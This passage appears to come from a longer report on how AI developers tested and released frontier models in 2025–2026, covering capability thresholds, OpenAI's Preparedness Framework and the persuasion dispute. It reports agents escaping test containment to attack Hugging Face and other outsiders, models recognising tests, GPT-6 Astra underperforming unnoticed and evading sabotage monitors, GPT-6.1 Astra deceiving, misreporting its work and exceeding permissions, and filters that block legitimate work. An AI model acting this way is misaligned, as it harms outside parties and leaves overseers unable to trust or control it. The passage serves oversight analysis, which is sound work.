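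Models from several companies show evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when they are being tested. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, interprets Google's safety report on that model as showing much higher evaluation awareness than before, with mixed evidence on how much this affected the results. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the company Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

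Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, models get better at recognizing tests with each generation. More capable models are better at noticing contradictory tool results, invented data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a certain response. Replaying real conversations helps only partly, because the simulated tools may still give inconsistent answers. Developers therefore have to keep rebuilding their tests, even when scores are far from perfect, because a test that seemed realistic to one model can look artificial to the next.

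Evaluation awareness mainly distorts tests of propensity. It affects tests of ability only if the model does worse on purpose or misunderstands what the tester wants. A model that completes a simulated 32-step attack can carry out such an attack, even if it knew this one was simulated.

### Tests that do harm

Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread to other computers might let it actually spread. They gave a minor real example of harm from testing, in which testers had used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for small jobs.

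In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. An independent investigation published by METR in August found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

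At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly, the earliest in April. According to the Anadolu news agency, Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computers. AISI's hacking tests, also in July, led to the attacks on outsiders described earlier.

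In all these cases, the tester had given a model with strong hacking skills a difficult task and left it some way of reaching the outside world. The incidents are stronger evidence of a lack of containment than of any wish to cause damage, but they also show that the models did not reliably stay within the limits of the test when nothing else stopped them. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", because the incidents made the company less certain.

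Testing a model before release no longer guarantees testing it before it can do harm, because models can now affect the outside world before they are released. An agent can act on other people's computers during the test, and the developer's staff may use the model for weeks before anyone else can. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks by the time the company announced it. Withholding a model does not protect the public if the model can reach the internet. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested that some models might need testing even before a company used them internally, and the experience of 2026 supports that suggestion.

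Tests can also help attackers even when no accident happens. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that questions written to measure a dangerous skill can be used to train another model in that skill, and that prompts that bring out a hidden ability work for criminals too. Publishing tests in full makes them easier for outsiders to check, but keeping some private withholds them from attackers and prevents developers from training a model to pass them, deliberately or not.

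Developers now test directly whether a model stays within its limits. In one OpenAI test, a model works on difficult hacking problems with a honeypot, a decoy it should leave alone, within reach. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built for security work, stayed within bounds 99.93 percent of the time, compared with 94.49 percent for its predecessor. That means it overstepped about once in 1,400 runs instead of once in 18. This is a large improvement if the model did not recognise the decoy, but a million runs at the newer rate would still include about 700 that went out of bounds. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026) also includes a version of the test, so the company does not use it only on specialised hacking models.

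To build a secure enough test environment, testers need to know how good the model is at breaking out, which is one of the things the test is meant to measure. The safest approach is to start with no outside connection, have people or other programs watch the model throughout, and give it more access only as the results come in. This takes longer and gives a less realistic picture of a model that will have full internet access once customers use it.

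## How a finding becomes a decision about release

Before a test result affects a release, people have to decide whether the model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and then whether those safeguards are good enough. Several AI companies have written rules for these decisions, based mostly on capability thresholds.

### How a threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model would make a particular kind of harm much more likely. Each threshold comes with a list of safeguards required once a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each of three kinds of ability, which the company calls tracked categories. It covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

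| Tracked category | High level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human help when connected to equipment |
| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new attacks when given only a general goal |
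| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

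The decision has four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, each with a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more evidence, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.
3. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could come about and how well each safeguard works.
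4. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive has chosen makes the decision. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it.

The score in the first step is only a guide. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, so the group can decide that a model has crossed a threshold even if its scores are slightly below it.

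### Whether a list can catch an unlisted danger

These rules apply however a model acquired an ability, so a hacking skill that nobody trained for counts as much as one the developer wanted. A list can therefore cover untrained abilities, as long as somebody has foreseen the danger and included it.

OpenAI has five criteria for adding a tracked category. There must be a plausible path from the ability to severe harm, a way to measure the ability, and a realistic threat of harm on that scale. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The first two criteria are a problem for unforeseen abilities, because when someone discovers one, there may be no worked-out path to harm and no test for the ability.

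OpenAI has a second list, called "research categories", for dangers that do not yet meet the criteria. It includes deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication and undermining safeguards. OpenAI promises to study these dangers, develop tests and publish summaries where feasible. Some of them can affect a release indirectly. For example, if a model at the High level turns out to be able to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI has to show that the safeguards would still hold.

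OpenAI can add a danger to either list based on its own research or advice from outside experts and governments. It reviews the framework at least once a year and has a faster procedure for urgent risks. But the tests it must run on every covered model before release are for the tracked categories. The rules also cover minor updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability, though staff can notice a gain only in an ability they measure. OpenAI can therefore act on an unlisted danger, but its rules do not require it to search for one in any particular way.

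Google DeepMind takes a similar approach. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a process that includes "systematic risk identification" as well as tests for listed dangers. In April 2026, the company added lower thresholds in some fields to spot less extreme risks sooner, but these don't help with dangers in fields nobody has listed.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign must always assess four risks: loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other serious risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. The duty to search is valuable,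 but nobody can easily check whether a developer has searched hard enough.

There is no clear public case of a developer adding a category because of a test result. Flynn and colleagues say that DeepMind's manipulation threshold builds on research into how models manipulate people, but the company published its large experiments with volunteers six months later. The closest case is OpenAI's response to the events of summer 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said that it needed to go beyond its existing framework because of the attack on Hugging Face and the progress of its coming models.

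OpenAI's framework already listed hacking as a danger when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. However, OpenAI mainly monitored the uses it considered riskiest and did not cover every test in which a model could use tools. The framework also required safeguards for models at the High level mainly before release or large-scale internal use. A framework can therefore fail to prevent harm from a danger it lists if the harm occurs at a stage the developer considered less risky.

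### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the framework's definition of the Critical level as a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and did not make it a research category either. Sixteen months later, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) incorrectly listed persuasion as still tracked.

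OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria, which require severe harm, and that many of the risks from persuasion needed solutions from society as a whole. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its published rules for how models should behave. It also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates covert influence operations. It supports C2PA, a standard for recording where content came from, and state laws on the same subject.

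The first reason is somewhat convincing. To do $200 billion of damage, a model would have to persuade 200 million people to give up $1,000 each. Persuasion also fits poorly with the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, since most of the change in opinion wears off within months. However, an election result usually stands even if voters later change their minds back.

The second reason is less convincing. Labels that show where content came from may help against forged pictures, but Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it said it was a human or an AI. A ban on political campaigning applies to customers, but the jump in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o came from OpenAI's own post-training, and only a test of the model would have revealed it. Fortune (2025) reports that the removal drew criticism at the time. Mowshowitz accepts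 that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but denies that this excuses OpenAI from doing its part.

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach five months later. Flynn and colleagues set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so cause extra expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. DeepMind can therefore count many small changes together, and the harm does not have to be immediate.

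DeepMind's definition gives no number for a substantial change or a severe scale, and in March 2026 King still called the threshold exploratory. She said the company planned to study manipulation by AI agents and through sound, images and video. Once a model reaches one of DeepMind's thresholds, the company has to review the evidence that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level before releasing the model.

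The EU code addresses manipulation aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions, because such manipulation could undermine democracy and fundamental rights. OpenAI has signed the code, so it has agreed to assess this risk for Europe, although its own framework leaves it out.

OpenAI may well be right that persuasion seldom causes harm on the scale its framework requires. But removing the category also ended its commitment to measure the ability before each major release, and persuasion is easier to measure safely than almost any other dangerous ability. Making persuasion a research category would at least have committed the company to developing better tests. OpenAI's later announcements, up to November 2026, have mostly been about how it monitors, trains and contains its agents, and it doesn't seem to have restored persuasion to either list.

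### Claude Mythos Preview: restricting the whole model

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview mainly because of its lead in hacking. In April 2026, the company gave it only to selected partners so they could find and repair flaws in their own software first.

AISI's own tests and the ExploitBench researchers' check of Anthropic's transcripts supported the finding, but Anthropic still decided who should have the model.

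The restriction gained only a little time, because Anthropic released the slightly more capable Claude Mythos 5 in June. Limiting the number of customers also did nothing to prevent accidents during testing, such as when agents running Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in AISI's July tests.

### GPT-6 Astra: restricting one ability

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

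OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws, made public between June and August, in the same part of the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In other tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

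OpenAI released Astra two days later and tried to withhold only its dangerous abilities, whereas Anthropic had kept a whole model from the public. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks, including writing code to prove that a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work, and planned to extend it to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

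This approach depends on how well the safeguards work. On a set of prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 59 percent. In public use, the attacker would also have to get past separate filters and avoid a ban, so the real chance should be lower. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the filters may also block legitimate work, including work unrelated to hacking.

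Another safeguard, one of the main ones behind the release, is a set of programs that read the model's reasoning, watch its actions and stop it if it seems to be exceeding its authority. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its own internal use this way added about 20 percent to the computation being monitored. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform without being noticed, it succeeded. It also sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks, though OpenAI stresses that it had mostly instructed the model to evade them.

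OpenAI relied on evidence that Astra would be less likely to misbehave. It put models in simulated hacking tests where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra attacked outside targets more often than Sol did. The tasks were different, and Astra may not have believed that AISI's targets were real. But given AISI's result, OpenAI's tests alone do not show that Astra is generally safer than Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere.

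Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, and the board could reverse it. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI had planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's hacking abilities before release. These testers could inform the decision, but the framework gave them no power to veto it.

By 29 September, OpenAI had built Astra into "dots", agents that run continuously. In the autumn, it also released GPT-6 Cyber, the separate model for security work.

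### GPT-6.1 Astra: holding back a model for its behaviour

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. It made this decision because of how the model behaved, not because the model had crossed a new threshold of ability. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking first.

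According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the model was otherwise an improvement. It wrote better, managed complicated jobs on its own and gave up less easily. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off, because the company wants a model that keeps working when a task gets hard but still stays within its limits. That persistence can lead an agent past its limits, as happened in AISI's July tests.

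OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, and the company made the decision. No outside organisation seems to have published tests of the model. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still named it as one the company was holding back. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI hopes to reuse the underlying model in future versions of GPT-6 and is investigating what went wrong.

A system based only on thresholds of ability would probably have missed this problem, because the model's propensities had changed. The framework treats propensity mainly as a question about safeguards. Once a model is dangerous enough, OpenAI has to show that the model will not cause severe harm by itself, and can use evidence that it follows instructions and does not deceive people. Since November, OpenAI has also described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to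 internal use, and another before release.

### Developers as their own judges

The people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release also run the company that wants to sell it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. OpenAI has to arrange independent tests only if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available.

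The three cautious decisions are weak evidence about how the system works in general, because the public hears about a decision mainly when a company chooses to announce it. If leaders overruled their advisers and released a model, outsiders might never find out. Defenders of the system can point out that the companies made sacrifices in all three cases. Anthropic gave up sales, and OpenAI delayed one model and shelved another. OpenAI employees can also report suspected breaches of the framework and ask for a summary of test results.

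Outside testing gives some protection even when the tester cannot block a release. AISI's results on Astra mean that OpenAI's claims about the model's behaviour no longer rest only on OpenAI's own tests. An outside body can provide this check only if the company gives it access to the model, ideally before release, and lets it publish what it finds.

### Thresholds that are vague or move

OpenAI's framework does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" target has to be, though its thresholds depend on these words. The company took more than three weeks to go from being unable to rule out the Critical level to confirming that Astra had reached it, and it continued some of its work on the model under stricter controls during that time. It announced in the same post that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient. Because OpenAI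 decided both when the model had reached the threshold and when the safeguards were good enough, nobody outside the company can say whether the rule about halting development ever took effect.

If OpenAI had defined the Critical level more exactly, as a score on ExploitBench, the threshold would have depended on a test whose answers the model might have seen. Some room for judgement is therefore sensible, but the company could publish in advance what evidence would count.

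Companies also change the rules. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the April 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which the company said it had not used in practice. Fortune reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told his followers that the company was reducing its commitments by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Under the new rules, such models ordinarily need no extra safeguards unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in ability. Adler was still glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

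The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Without such a clause, a careful company could lose customers to a careless one with no benefit to the public. But if several companies had the same clause, each could cite another's lower standard as a reason to lower its own.

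Revising a threshold is reasonable when a company has learned something, but less so when a model is about to cross it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update was made. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting the document. In late September, OpenAI published advice on safer reinforcement learning that included safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling them "an aspirational north star" and saying that it was still working on a framework to codify its practices. OpenAI was using safety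 cases by November, but no revised *Preparedness Framework* seems to have appeared.

### Warnings as advertising

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors how powerful it is. People made this complaint about Claude Mythos Preview, and it could also apply to Astra, since the security companies that read OpenAI's warning might buy its hacking tools.

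A warning can be good publicity and still be true. Epoch AI's index supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was well ahead in hacking, and AISI's simulated attacks were independent of Anthropic's account. The complaint that a warning is publicity is harder to answer when nobody outside the company can test the model. That complaint fits GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because few customers want an agent that misreports its own work, though OpenAI may still gain a reputation for caution. Neither Rai nor Digital Trends reports how often the model was deceptive or took unauthorised actions, so readers cannot compare it with the version that OpenAI did release.
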